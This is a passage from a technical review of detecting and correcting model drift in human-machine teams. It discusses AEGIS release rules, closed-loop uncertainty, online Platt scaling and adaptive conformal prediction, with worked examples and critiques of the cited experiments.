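In one round, a batch of 100 patients with extremely distorted inputs gave the maximum drift score of 1.0. The new model received full approval even though its sensitivity was 0.697, lower than the 0.702 that had led to clinical review in the previous round. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the parallel alarm handles such cases and that the other rules alone would have required a review. Anyone who looked only at the release decision would have seen a clean approval. The thresholds also leave a gap, so a drift score of 0.80 triggers neither closer monitoring nor the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap on purpose, to stop decisions from switching back and forth between the two, but a team copying the rules might prefer to extend closer monitoring up to 0.90.

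The second demonstration, on outlining brain tumours in scans, used a real change from one group of patients to another. The alarm goes off whenever performance on the newest batch is lower than on the previous one. In the third round, a fall in the score from 0.748 to 0.745 triggered it. With about 200 patients in each batch, the standard error of that difference is around 0.03, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A cumulative sum with an allowance would not have raised an alarm over it.

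In the later rounds, AEGIS rejected five models in a row because their benchmark scores had fallen from 0.742 to about 0.70. Meanwhile, scores on new batches rose from 0.89 to as high as 0.93. Whether those rejections were right depends on which patients the hospital will treat next. A fixed benchmark protects against gradual decline, but it also keeps its old labels. If the correct answers change, a model that has learned the new ones will score lower on it.

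For a human-machine team, the main omission in AEGIS is calibration. The system records Brier scores but does not use them in any decision, so a model could lose its calibration, keep its sensitivity and still pass every check. A team could add the calibration gap above its cut-off to the release rules and run the cumulative sum as a further alarm for the current model. It would also need trustworthy labels for each new batch, which AEGIS assumes are available. In an earlier version of their paper, Afdideh and colleagues list what to record with each decision: the metrics, the thresholds in force, the exact datasets, the drift statistics and the rule that applied. A human-machine team should also record who supplied the corrections and whether they had seen the model's answer.

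### What is missing in practice

Rao and colleagues based their report on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, with a focus on generative AI. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common each problem is. Several difficulties affect every method described so far. Participants reported that teams lack agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation matters, and that good reference answers are scarce. Logs are often scattered across systems, which makes it hard to connect a model's answer with a later correction. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty of the monitoring results.

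The longest list of problems concerns how people interact with the system. Researchers know little about who users are, what they intend, or how their behaviour changes as they get used to a model. Teams already collect usage data that could help but barely use it. Asking users directly works poorly because they ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

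The flood team could start with data its software already has, such as how long the analyst spends on each tile and how often she changes the label at each level of confidence. If she starts to correct fewer tiles at the same level of confidence, the model may have improved or she may be looking less carefully. The team cannot tell which from usage data alone, but it can find out by secretly planting tiles with wrong labels. If she usually approves 10% of these, the team can keep a cumulative sum for her as well, adding 0.90 for each one she approves, subtracting 0.10 for each one she catches, and subtracting an allowance each time. When both alarms are running, a rise in her total is also a reason to distrust the model's alarm if it hasn't gone off.

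## Recalibrating from human corrections: closed-loop uncertainty

When a model's confidence is wrong but still ranks its answers well, a team can correct the confidence without changing the model. It could do this once, after an alarm, or gradually, as human corrections arrive. Closed-loop uncertainty (CLU) does it gradually. Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael introduced CLU in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* and tested it on the curve-marking task, where the machine is right if its mark falls within a tolerance $T$ of the person's.

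### How CLU works

CLU starts with another model's confidence, called the baseline, and learns how far to raise or lower it. In the main experiment, the baseline comes from a naive Bayes model, which treats the features of each point on a curve as independent and normally distributed. It learns from past curves to estimate the probability that a point lies within $T$ of the person's mark. Its confidence in a new machine mark is the average of these probabilities over all points within $T$ of that mark.

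This average tends to be too low. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and the machine's mark is 0.05 from the person's, so it is correct. Even a model that predicted the person's click exactly would have a confidence of about 75%, because only three quarters of the surrounding points would be within 0.10 of that click. This is probably part of the reason the baseline was underconfident for most of the experiment.

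At each trial $t$, CLU first looks at how much the baseline confidence $C_t$ has changed since the previous trial and assigns the change to one of three states:

$$\Delta C_t=C_t-C_{t-1},\qquad S_t=\left\lfloor \tfrac{3}{2}\,\Delta C_t+\tfrac{5}{2}\right\rfloor$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, state 1 is a fall of more than a third, state 3 is a rise of at least a third, and state 2 is any change in between.

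CLU then chooses one of 15 actions, $A=-1,-\tfrac{6}{7},\dots,\tfrac{6}{7},1$. A negative action moves the confidence that fraction of the way to 0, and a positive one moves it that fraction of the way to 1:

$$C'_t=\begin{cases}C_t+A\,C_t & \text{if } A\le 0\\ C_t+A\,(1-C_t) & \text{if } A>0\end{cases}$$

The action 3/7 changes a confidence of 0.4 to 0.657, and −3/7 changes it to 0.229. CLU applies the action with the highest learned value in the current state and outputs the result. If no action has a positive value yet, it outputs the baseline unchanged.

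To learn these values, CLU tries out random actions on past trials. It calculates the machine's accuracy $\bar p_t$ over the last 24 trials, then two mean squared distances from that accuracy: $D_t$ for the baseline confidences and $D'_t$ for the adjusted ones. The reward is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}1-D'_t & \text{if } D'_t<D_t\\ -D'_t & \text{if } D'_t\ge D_t\end{cases}$$

Suppose the baseline gave 0.4 on every recent trial and the machine was always right. Then the distance $D_t$ is 0.36. The action 3/7 reduces it to 0.118 and gives a reward of 0.882, while −3/7 increases it to 0.595 and gives a reward of −0.595.

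Finally, Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, updates the value $Q$ of the action in that state:

$$Q(S_t,A_t)\leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t)+\lambda\bigl[R_t+\gamma\max_a Q(S'_t,a)-Q(S_t,A_t)\bigr]$$

Here $S'_t$ is the state that the adjusted confidence would have produced. Both the learning rate $\lambda$ and the weight on later rewards $\gamma$ are 0.1. If all values start at zero, the action 3/7 now has a value of 0.088, and CLU will use it until another action does better. (The printed formulas contain small counting errors. For example, the window as defined has 25 trials, but the formula for accuracy divides by 24.)

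The reward separates improvements from failures well but hardly separates good adjustments from excessive ones. If the machine is right 75% of the time and the baseline is 0.4, an action of 4/7 gives a confidence of 74.3% and receives a reward of 1.00. An action of 1 gives a confidence of 100%, which is 25 points too high, but still receives a reward of 0.94.

Q-learning also seems unnecessary here. It suits problems where a learner has to try an action to discover its effect, and where the action influences what happens next. But CLU's adjustments do not affect the machine's marks, the person's marks or the baseline, so a program could compute the error of each of the 15 actions after every trial and pick the best.

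The states would cause problems in other applications. Consecutive curves within a phase are similar, so a large jump in the baseline might be meaningful. But the flood analyst's tiles may arrive in any order, and CLU could give the same tile a different confidence depending on which tile came before it.

### Results by tolerance

The score is 1 − MAE, as defined earlier, and higher is better.

| Tolerance | Machine's accuracy | Baseline score | CLU score | Improvement |
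|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.471 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 6% |
| 0.04 | 0.625 | 0.507 | 0.675 | 33% |
| 0.06 | 0.734 | 0.444 | 0.676 | 52% |
| 0.08 | 0.796 | 0.427 | 0.718 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 0.832 | 0.440 | 0.704 | 60% |
| 0.12 | 0.857 | 0.463 | 0.729 | 57% |
| 0.14 | 0.879 | 0.485 | 0.742 | 53% |
| 0.16 | 0.898 | 0.509 | 0.753 | 48% |
| 0.18 | 0.908 | 0.537 | 0.727 | 35% |
| 0.20 | 0.923 | 0.560 | 0.764 | 36% |

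CLU did better than the baseline at every tolerance, by 45% on average and by up to 68%. The average distance between confidence and accuracy fell from 50 points to 29. This is a large reduction, but confidence that far off is still a poor guide to which answers need checking.

The baseline was also easy to beat. A model that always predicts 50% is never more than 50 points from the accuracy, so it scores at least 0.5. The naive Bayes baseline scored below 0.5 at five of the ten tolerances and averaged 0.498. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the baseline as the most accurate of the simple models the researchers tried.

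A model that always reports 100% confidence would have a 1 − MAE score equal to the machine's accuracy, because its distance from an accuracy of $P$ is $1-P$. It would therefore beat CLU at the eight tolerances from 0.06 upwards. It would be useless to an analyst, and its high score partly reflects the weakness of 1 − MAE described earlier. But the comparison also shows that CLU remained underconfident. At a tolerance of 0.20, CLU's confidences were 24 points from the accuracy on average. Because the machine was right 92.3% of the time, confidence could exceed accuracy by only about 8 points on average, so most of the 24 points must come from confidences that were too low.

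### Why CLU fails on the first trial after a change

CLU performed worst in phase I, which was the easiest phase for the machine. The curves in this phase are simple steps and the machine placed every mark correctly, but CLU had no past trials to learn from. The baseline did very badly because step-shaped curves do not fit its assumption that features are normally distributed. According to the paper, the baseline also kept changing during the phase, which undid some of CLU's adjustments.

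The baseline clearly beat CLU on the first trials of phases II and III, when the curves changed and the machine's accuracy fell sharply. By then CLU had learned to raise the baseline's low confidence. CLU doesn't use the curves as input, so it could not detect the drop in accuracy until the person corrected a mark. For example, if the baseline gives 40%, CLU raises this to 75%, and accuracy drops from 100% to 40%, the baseline matches the new accuracy only because it was already too low before the change.

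CLU overtook the baseline again within a few trials. The paper attributes this to the machine regaining accuracy as it trained on the new curves, which made raised confidence appropriate again. The machine lost little more accuracy in Phases IV and V. The experiment therefore shows that CLU can correct lasting underconfidence, but it barely tests the more dangerous case, in which accuracy falls and stays low.

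A long window would be a disadvantage in that case. If the machine were right on all seven trials of phase I but only half of those in phase II, its accuracy over the window would still be about 75% at the end of phase II, and CLU would aim for a confidence 25 points too high. The 24-trial window also covers most of a 35-trial run, so CLU discards old results only near the end, and the experiment cannot show how CLU would behave over months of use.

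### Other baselines and a simple alternative

An appendix to *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* tests three other baselines with the same settings. The first replaces the normal distributions in naive Bayes with kernel density estimates, which are smoothed versions of the observed data. It scored higher than the original baseline in some trials. CLU improved it noticeably, but the result was somewhat worse than CLU with the original baseline.

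Another baseline gives 100% confidence if the machine was right on the previous trial and 0% if it was wrong. Applying CLU to it made little difference, with slightly worse results in phase I and slightly better results from phase III. The researchers suggest that this baseline gives the states too little information. The form of the adjustment also prevents CLU from correcting both 0% and 100%, although both are too extreme. After two trials with the same result, CLU is in state 2 whether the baseline is at 0% or 100%, and a single action cannot raise one and lower the other.

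The last baseline is a constant 50%, and CLU improved on it. Since this baseline never changes, CLU is always in state 2 and learns a single action, which sets the confidence to one of 15 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The reward is highest for the value closest to the machine's recent accuracy, so CLU is in effect slowly calculating a moving average of that accuracy, rounded to one of the 15 values.

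That raises the question of whether an ordinary moving average would do as well as CLU with the naive Bayes baseline. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but a rough calculation suggests that it would do better on this score. When accuracy is steady at 80%, the average of the last six results is typically 13 points away from it, so it would score about 0.87. CLU scored 0.72 at the tolerance where the machine's accuracy was closest to 80%. The changes between phases would hurt the moving average, but it would have to be more than twice as far off to do as badly. Even the rule that copies the previous result should score about 0.71 when averaged over the ten tolerances, the same as CLU. (This estimate assumes that accuracy changes slowly from trial to trial.)

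A moving average gives every tile the same confidence, which is a drawback for the flood analyst. CLU keeps the baseline's ranking within each state, except when the action is 1 or −1. This would be an advantage if the baseline ranked the machine's marks well, but 1 − MAE does not measure how well it ranked them.

The researchers also trained CLU on nearly the same quantity that they used to judge it, since the reward and the score both measure how far confidences are from an average accuracy. The other problem mentioned earlier was that they tuned the settings on the evaluation runs. This probably had little effect for the window length or the number of actions, since lengths from 2 to 25 gave similar results and any number of actions above three worked about equally well. The number of states mattered more, and three did best. The researchers don't prove that CLU will be well calibrated.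 Q-learning finds the actions with the highest reward if it tries every action in every state often enough, but if the reward is poorly chosen, those actions will produce poor confidences.

A better test would run a moving average and standard recalibration methods on the same 1,050 trials and compare Brier scores. It should also include a baseline that becomes overconfident. The researchers planned to extend the method to mapping regions in satellite images and to add drift detection, but no published test of CLU on that task seems to have followed.

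### Anticipating drift with a simulated viewer

In 2020, Michael and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory suggested reinforcement learning from the number of corrections, but warned that the analyst might have to make too many corrections before it worked. They proposed three kinds of cognitive feedback, meaning information about the analyst's mental state. In self-reported feedback, the analyst says whether the workload is too heavy, too light or fine. Implicit feedback comes from physical signs such as pupil size, and modelled feedback comes from a computer simulation of a person doing the task.

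In a 2023 workshop study, Scheuerman and colleagues tested modelled feedback by building a simulated viewer with ACT-R, a software model of human thought, and an extension that predicts eye movements. The viewer scanned each curve and then chose a point at random, because the real choice depends on personal preference. The researchers added timings from the scan, such as how long the viewer took to reach each point, to the naive Bayes confidence model as extra features. Unlike CLU, this model can respond to a new kind of curve before the person corrects anything.

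| Phase | Without timings | With timings |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.287 | 0.329 |
| II | 0.551 | 0.581 |
| III | 0.586 | 0.612 |
| IV | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| V | 0.545 | 0.605 |

The study labels these figures mean absolute error (MAE), but as explained earlier, they are probably 1 − MAE, so higher is better. Their average without timings, 0.496, is also close to the journal paper's baseline average of 0.498.

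On that reading, the timings raised the average score by about 0.05, compared with about 0.21 for CLU. The averages for whole phases do not show whether the timings helped on the first trial after a change, when they would be most useful. Noisier curves also change how the viewer scans, so a simple measure of noise might have worked just as well, but the study did not test one. The simulated viewer also could not anticipate a change in the person's own preference, because the curve would look the same.

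### Online Platt scaling

Platt scaling is an older way to correct confidence. It can fix a problem that CLU's single action cannot, because it can raise low confidences and lower high ones at the same time. It first converts a confidence $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, then multiplies by one number, adds another, and converts back:

$$p'=\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\bigr)$$

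A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 moves all confidences towards 50%, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. With two labels, temperature scaling sets $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature.

Teams normally fit $a$ and $b$ once, on a fixed set of past cases. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) updates them after every outcome, starting from $a=1$ and $b=0$ and moving both in the direction that would have reduced the log loss on the latest case. With the paper's settings, one wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers the confidence of the next such answer to about 84.5%, and one right answer raises it to about 90.5%. If the model is right nine times out of ten, these changes roughly cancel.

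Gupta and Ramdas tested the method on simulated streams of 6,000 cases, training the original model on the first 1,000. In one stream, the inputs drifted until the model's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the online method made $a$ negative, which reversed the predictions. They also sorted four public datasets by features such as customers' age to create drift. On these datasets, online updates gave lower calibration error than the original model or a fixed correction. Refitting $a$ and $b$ every few hundred cases, using all past cases, did almost as well on these datasets but much worse on simulated drift.

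A further step, called tracking, worked best throughout. It sorts the corrected confidences into ten bins and replaces each confidence with the share of past cases in its bin that turned out positive. If forecasts between 70% and 80% have come true 85% of the time, the next such forecast becomes 85%. On most datasets, tracking reduced sharpness, a measure of how well the bins separate the two outcomes, very little. These experiments are more convincing than CLU's because they cover several kinds of drift and use the same settings throughout. However, the correct answer arrived immediately after every prediction, and no person was involved.

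Online Platt scaling also adapts more slowly as audited tiles accumulate. Suppose every audited tile has 90% confidence and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If the method has just started, it removes half of the 20-point gap in about 10 audited tiles, but if it has already processed 1,000 without drift, it takes about 60. A team that expects abrupt changes could restart the method after an alarm. Gupta and Ramdas suggest a more principled remedy for future work, using algorithms designed to perform well on the most recent data.

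### Simpler corrections

The simplest correction that keeps the ranking is to subtract the recent calibration gap. With a gap of 15 points, a new confidence of 92% becomes 77%. This works well if the gap is similar at all levels of confidence.

If it isn't, the team can estimate accuracy separately for each confidence bin. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a version that uses only recent cases, leaves the model as it is, and changes the cut-off for acting on its answers. This version calculates the accuracy in each bin and looks for inversions, where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. It merges any inverted bins into a group that the system should not act on, then sets the cut-off at the lowest confidence where accuracy exceeds a target.

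This method needs many recent checks. Suppose the flood model is right on 93% of tiles at 90–95% confidence but only 88% of those at 95–100%. The method would then require review of both groups, and the analyst would have to open thousands of extra tiles. But if only 50 tiles in each group were audited, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the inversion could easily be chance.

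| Method | What it learns | Effect on the ranking of cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average of accuracy | One number | Removes it | Cannot tell the analyst which cases to check |
| Subtracting the recent gap | One number | Keeps it | Same correction at every level of confidence |
| CLU | One action for each of three states | Keeps it within a state, but not always between states | Depends on the order of cases |
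| Recent accuracy by bin | One number per bin | Can change it | Needs many recent checks in each bin |
| Online Platt scaling | Two numbers | Keeps it unless $a$ becomes zero or negative | Responds more slowly as its history grows |
| Online Platt scaling with tracking | Two numbers, plus one per bin | Can change it | Includes old results in each bin's average |

With 40 audited tiles per batch, the flood team should probably start by subtracting the gap, using separate gaps above and below the analyst's cut-off. Online Platt scaling becomes more attractive once the team has a few hundred checks at different levels of confidence. If the team fits one correction to all the analyst's checks, it should weight each check by the inverse of its chance of selection, as when estimating accuracy. Otherwise the low-confidence tiles, which she always opens, will largely determine the correction for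 the high-confidence tiles that go into the map unseen.

### What the guarantees cover

Online Platt scaling has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases, including one with drift. Its total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed $a$ and $b$, chosen with hindsight, by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. For moderate values of $a$ and $b$ (a combined size of up to 2), this limit is about 380 for 1,000 cases, or 0.38 per case. That is nearly as large as the whole log loss of a typical model, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at this scale. After 100,000 cases, the limit is below 0.01 per case. But the best fixed correction may still be poor if the model is overconfident in one season and underconfident in the next.

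Other methods guarantee calibration itself. They choose at random between neighbouring confidences, because an opponent who could predict the exact confidence could always arrange for it to be wrong. But calibrated forecasts can still be useless. When Gupta and Ramdas ran one such method on five years of hourly rain records from Pittsburgh, it ended up forecasting a 35% chance of rain every time, close to the average of 37%. They therefore also apply the method within bins that depend on the model's predictions. With ten bins, their upper bound on the expected calibration error is 0.25 after 10,000 cases and 0.07 after a million.

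Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, show how to calibrate predictions without making them much worse. Their method achieves a calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$ and raises the Brier score by at most $\varepsilon^2$, using a number of cases proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Earlier methods needed a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$ or $1/\varepsilon^8$. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.05 takes 8,000 cases with the new method and 160,000 with the better of the earlier ones.

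These are worst-case results, and calibration is usually easier on real data, as the good performance of online Platt scaling suggests. Still, the results show that no method can guarantee good calibration for every possible sequence after only 35 trials or a few hundred audits. Hu and colleagues also define calibration over the whole sequence, so their guarantee, like a pooled calibration gap, can miss miscalibration within parts of it.

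*Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) deals more directly with drift. Its guarantees are tighter when the environment changes less, and its algorithms work without advance knowledge of the amount of change. Their predictions do not use information about each case, an extension the paper leaves for future work, so a team could not yet apply the algorithms directly to correct a model's confidence.

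Even with a guarantee, recalibration that uses only the model's confidence cannot separate new errors from correct predictions made with the same confidence. In the earlier example, the bank's new threshold for suspicious transactions lowers the model's accuracy from 98% to 88%. Recalibration will eventually lower the confidence to 88% for every payment. This matches the average accuracy, but if the bank reviews every payment below 90% confidence, its staff must check them all, even though the new errors lie only in the tenth of payments between the old and new thresholds. To find those errors efficiently, the bank has to retrain the model or calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for payments of different sizes.

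## Adjusting prediction sets online, with error guarantees

Calibration is hard to guarantee from a few hundred corrections, partly because confidence has to match accuracy at every confidence level. Prediction sets allow a more modest guarantee. The model outputs a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence score, and the team requires only that the set contain the correct label at a chosen rate. A simple rule can keep average coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, close to that rate under any kind of drift, as long as the correct answers keep arriving.

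### Conformal prediction

Suppose the flood software now chooses among five labels. For one tile, the model gives open water 55%, shadow 30%, wet soil 10%, flooded crops 4% and dry land 1%. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which of these labels belong in the prediction set. It uses a score $s(x,y)$ that measures how badly label $y$ fits case $x$. For a classifier, the score is usually one minus the model's probability for the label, so the five scores here are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99.

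To get sets with 90% coverage, the team works as follows:

1. Take 99 checked tiles that the model did not train on, and compute the score of the correct label for each.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$.
3. For a new tile, include every label whose score is at most $q$.

If $q$ is 0.75, the set for this tile is open water and shadow.

The coverage follows from an argument about ranks. The score of the new tile's correct label and the 99 old scores make 100 in total. If the new tile is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $n$ checked cases and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. A bad model produces larger sets than a good one but has the same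 coverage.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the samples of 99 tiles the team might have drawn. The coverage from any one sample typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

The argument holds only if the 100 tiles are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent tiles from an unchanging source meet this condition. When a winter tile follows 99 summer ones, its score will tend to rank high, so the tiles are not exchangeable. If a quarter of winter tiles have correct labels that score above 0.75, coverage falls to 75%. Under concept drift, the sets will look the same as before even if coverage falls.

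*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found a failure of this kind on air-quality data, where coverage fell in the first weeks of deployment and stayed low. One remedy is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This works only if the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. In the benchmark, weighting also left up to 76% of points without a usable interval.

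### Widening after a miss, narrowing after a success

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the sets after every answer. Their method keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which decides how many of the old scores the threshold must exceed, and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next set. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that moves the threshold directly:

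$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(e_t-\alpha)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 and a target miss rate of 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level on average only when 10% of sets miss.

The rule comes from a standard way of estimating a quantile. The 90% quantile of the scores is the value of $q$ that minimises an average loss, where the loss is 0.9 times the distance from $q$ for a score above $q$ and 0.1 times the distance for a score below it. Moving $q$ a small step down the slope of that case's loss after each case gives exactly the two adjustments above.

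The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Adding up the updates over $N$ cases gives

$$q_{N+1}-q_1=\eta\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{N}e_t-\alpha N\Bigr)$$

so the number of misses can be far from its target only if the threshold has moved a long way. But the threshold cannot move far. If it rises above 1, the set contains every label, a miss is impossible, and the threshold falls again. If it drops below 0, the set is empty, a miss is certain, and the threshold rises. It therefore moves by at most $1+\eta\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ from any starting point between 0 and 1, and

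$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{1+\eta\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)}{\eta N}=\frac{1.045}{0.05\,N}=\frac{20.9}{N}$$

After 100 cases, the bound is 0.209, so the miss rate could still be as high as 31%. After 1,000 cases, it is 0.021, so the miss rate must be between about 7.9% and 12.1%. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the result would hold even if an opponent chose the answers.

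Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90% and a step size of 0.005. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed miss rate, coverage sometimes moved far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage varied no more than chance would explain. They presented four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. A 500-day window is too long to show what happened in the first weeks of the crisis.

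Their other test predicted Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 US counties on election night 2020, with the counties ordered from the eastern time zone to Hawaii to imitate the order of reporting. The fixed method's coverage dropped where the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%. The adaptive method did much better than its guarantee required, because with such a small step the guarantee only keeps average error within about 181/N of its target after N counties, or 6 percentage points after 3,000.

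The choice of score also affected coverage. In the volatility test, the score was the size of the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility. Without that division, the score grew whenever the market became turbulent, so the right threshold changed more and coverage swung more widely.

### Starting from the person's set

None of this uses what the analyst knows. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a set of labels $H(x)$ that the person proposes, and the model then edits it to produce a final set $C(x)$. The edits have to satisfy two requirements. If the person's set contained the correct label, the final set should rarely lose it, and the paper calls such a loss counterfactual harm. If her set missed the correct label, the final set should often recover it, which the paper calls complementarity. Among all ways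 of editing that satisfy both, the best one has the smallest average set:

$$\min_C\ \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
&P(Y\notin C(X)\mid Y\in H(X))\le\varepsilon\\
&P(Y\in C(X)\mid Y\notin H(X))\ge 1-\delta
\end{aligned}$$

Noorani and colleagues prove that the solution needs only two thresholds. One, $b$, applies to labels the person proposed, and the other, $a$, applies to all other labels:

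$$C(x)=\{y\in H(x):\,s(x,y)\le b\}\ \cup\ \{y\notin H(x):\,s(x,y)\le a\}$$

with $s(x,y)=1-p(y\mid x)$. The reason is that every label adds one to the size of the set but helps to satisfy a requirement only in proportion to its probability. A label is worth including if its probability is high enough, and how high depends on which requirement it helps to satisfy.

For the tile above, suppose the analyst proposes shadow and flooded crops, with $b=0.95$ and $a=0.50$. Shadow scores 0.70, so the model keeps it. Flooded crops scores 0.96, so the model prunes it. The model adds open water, which she did not propose, because its score is only 0.45. Wet soil scores 0.90 and stays out, but the model would have kept it if she had proposed it.

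The theorem assumes that the person's set depends only on $x$, the information that determines the probabilities. If she has information beyond $x$, the ideal probabilities would also depend on the set she proposed. The coverage guarantees hold without ideal probabilities, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

If past and future cases are exchangeable, the team can compute both thresholds once from old cases. It takes $b$ from the cases in which the person's set contained the correct label and $a$ from the rest. People may change how they propose sets as they get used to the model, so the paper also gives an online version that extends the adaptive update. Once the correct label $y_t$ is known, only one threshold moves:

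$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if } y_t\in H(x_t):&\quad b_{t+1}=b_t+\eta\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{s(x_t,y_t)>b_t\}-\varepsilon\bigr)\\
\text{if } y_t\notin H(x_t):&\quad a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{s(x_t,y_t)>a_t\}-\delta\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the final set excludes the true label and 0 otherwise. We don't know in advance which case applies, but we don't need to, because the method tests each candidate label against the threshold that would apply if that label were correct.

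The earlier bound holds for each threshold separately, with $N$ counting only the relevant cases. Suppose the analyst's sets contain the correct label for 950 of 1,000 tiles. With a step of 0.05 and a harm target of 10%, the harm rate is within 2.2 points of its target. Only the other 50 tiles count towards the threshold for recovering labels she missed. If the team accepts that the model will fail to recover 30% of them, the bound is 20.7/50, or 41 points, so the actual failure rate could be as high as 71%. A more accurate analyst misses fewer labels, so it takes longer to guarantee that the model recovers enough of them.

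### What the collaborative experiments found

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the image task, a VGG19 network classified noisy photographs from ImageNet-16H, the dataset that Nalisnick and colleagues used. In the diagnosis task, GPT-4o and GPT-5 judged synthetic patient records from the DDXPlus dataset. The third task was to predict an interval for the violent crime rate in US communities. Each table entry gives coverage, then average set size (or interval width, for crime rates). The researchers gave the model-only sets roughly the same coverage as the collaborative sets so that their sizes could be compared.

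| Task and person's sets | Person alone | Person and model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, heavy noise, one label | 72.5% / 1.00 | 88.2% / 1.36 | 88.3% / 1.48 |
| Images, heavy noise, two labels | 80.1% / 2.00 | 90.2% / 1.49 | 90.7% / 1.65 |
| Images, lighter noise, one label | 92.6% / 1.00 | 97.6% / 1.43 | 97.6% / 2.27 |
| Images, lighter noise, two labels | 96.1% / 2.00 | 98.3% / 1.77 | 98.3% / 2.10 |
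| Diagnosis, GPT-4o, one label | 71% / 1.00 | 90% / 2.84 | 88% / 4.64 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4o, two labels | 87% / 1.95 | 93% / 3.14 | 90% / 9.12 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-5, one label | 71% / 1.00 | 91% / 1.59 | 91% / 1.76 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-5, two labels | 87% / 1.95 | 93% / 1.65 | 93% / 1.95 |
| Crime rates, weaker person | 76.0% / 0.581 | 86.2% / 0.380 | 86.2% / 0.394 |
| Crime rates, stronger person | 87.2% / 0.618 | 94.8% / 0.528 | 94.8% / 0.608 |

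(The paper's appendix attributes the same GPT-5 figures to GPT-5-mini.)

Coverage rose above the person's own mostly because of the chosen targets. For heavy noise and two labels, the targets were to lose at most 5% of the person's correct labels and to recover 70% of the missed ones. That implies coverage of 0.801 × 0.95 + 0.199 × 0.70, or 90.0%, close to the measured 90.2%. The real test is set size, and the collaborative sets were smaller than the model's own in every row, much smaller with GPT-4o but only about 10% smaller with GPT-5 and one proposed label. Some were even smaller than the person's sets, because the model pruned more labels than it added.

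No one worked with the model in the experiments. For the images, the labels came from real people, but the researchers pooled several people's answers to each image and took the one or two most common, which a single analyst couldn't do. For the diagnoses, they used the top of a list from a rule-based diagnostic system in place of a person's answer. For crime rates, they added random noise to the true value and drew an interval around the result. This simulated person had information about the answer that the model lacked, which probably made collaboration look more useful than it would be with a real analyst.

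The online tests changed the conditions during a stream of cases. In the image task, the noise went from heavy to lighter, the person's sets grew from two labels to three, or the test images came from categories absent from the calibration data. In the diagnosis task, the patients went from young to old, and the comparison was with fixed thresholds set using patients aged 1–30. In the crime-rate task, the communities appeared in order of the share of residents in one racial group. In the published graphs, the online method stays near its targets, while fixed thresholds drift away and do not recover. But the graphs show running averages over all cases so far, which make any failure just after a change harder to see. The change from two labels to three was also scripted, so it is a limited test of how people adapt to a model.

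### Real people and several rounds

A follow-up by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, did use real people. Its 50 participants each counted shapes in 20 cluttered images. A participant saw an image for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash analysed a noisy copy of the image and produced its own set. The participant then saw the image for another half second, revised the range, saw an updated set and gave a final range.

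The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the method with different targets. In a version with a strict limit on harm, participants who started with the correct count in their range gave it up 5.1% of the time when the model's set included it and 35.3% when it did not. In another version, participants who started without the correct count found it 35.8% of the time when the model's set included it and 6.4% when it did not. These differences may partly reflect harder images, on which both the model and the person were more likely to fail. Comparing the versions avoids this problem and also suggests that the sets influenced participants, who gave up correct answers more often when the limit on harm was looser.

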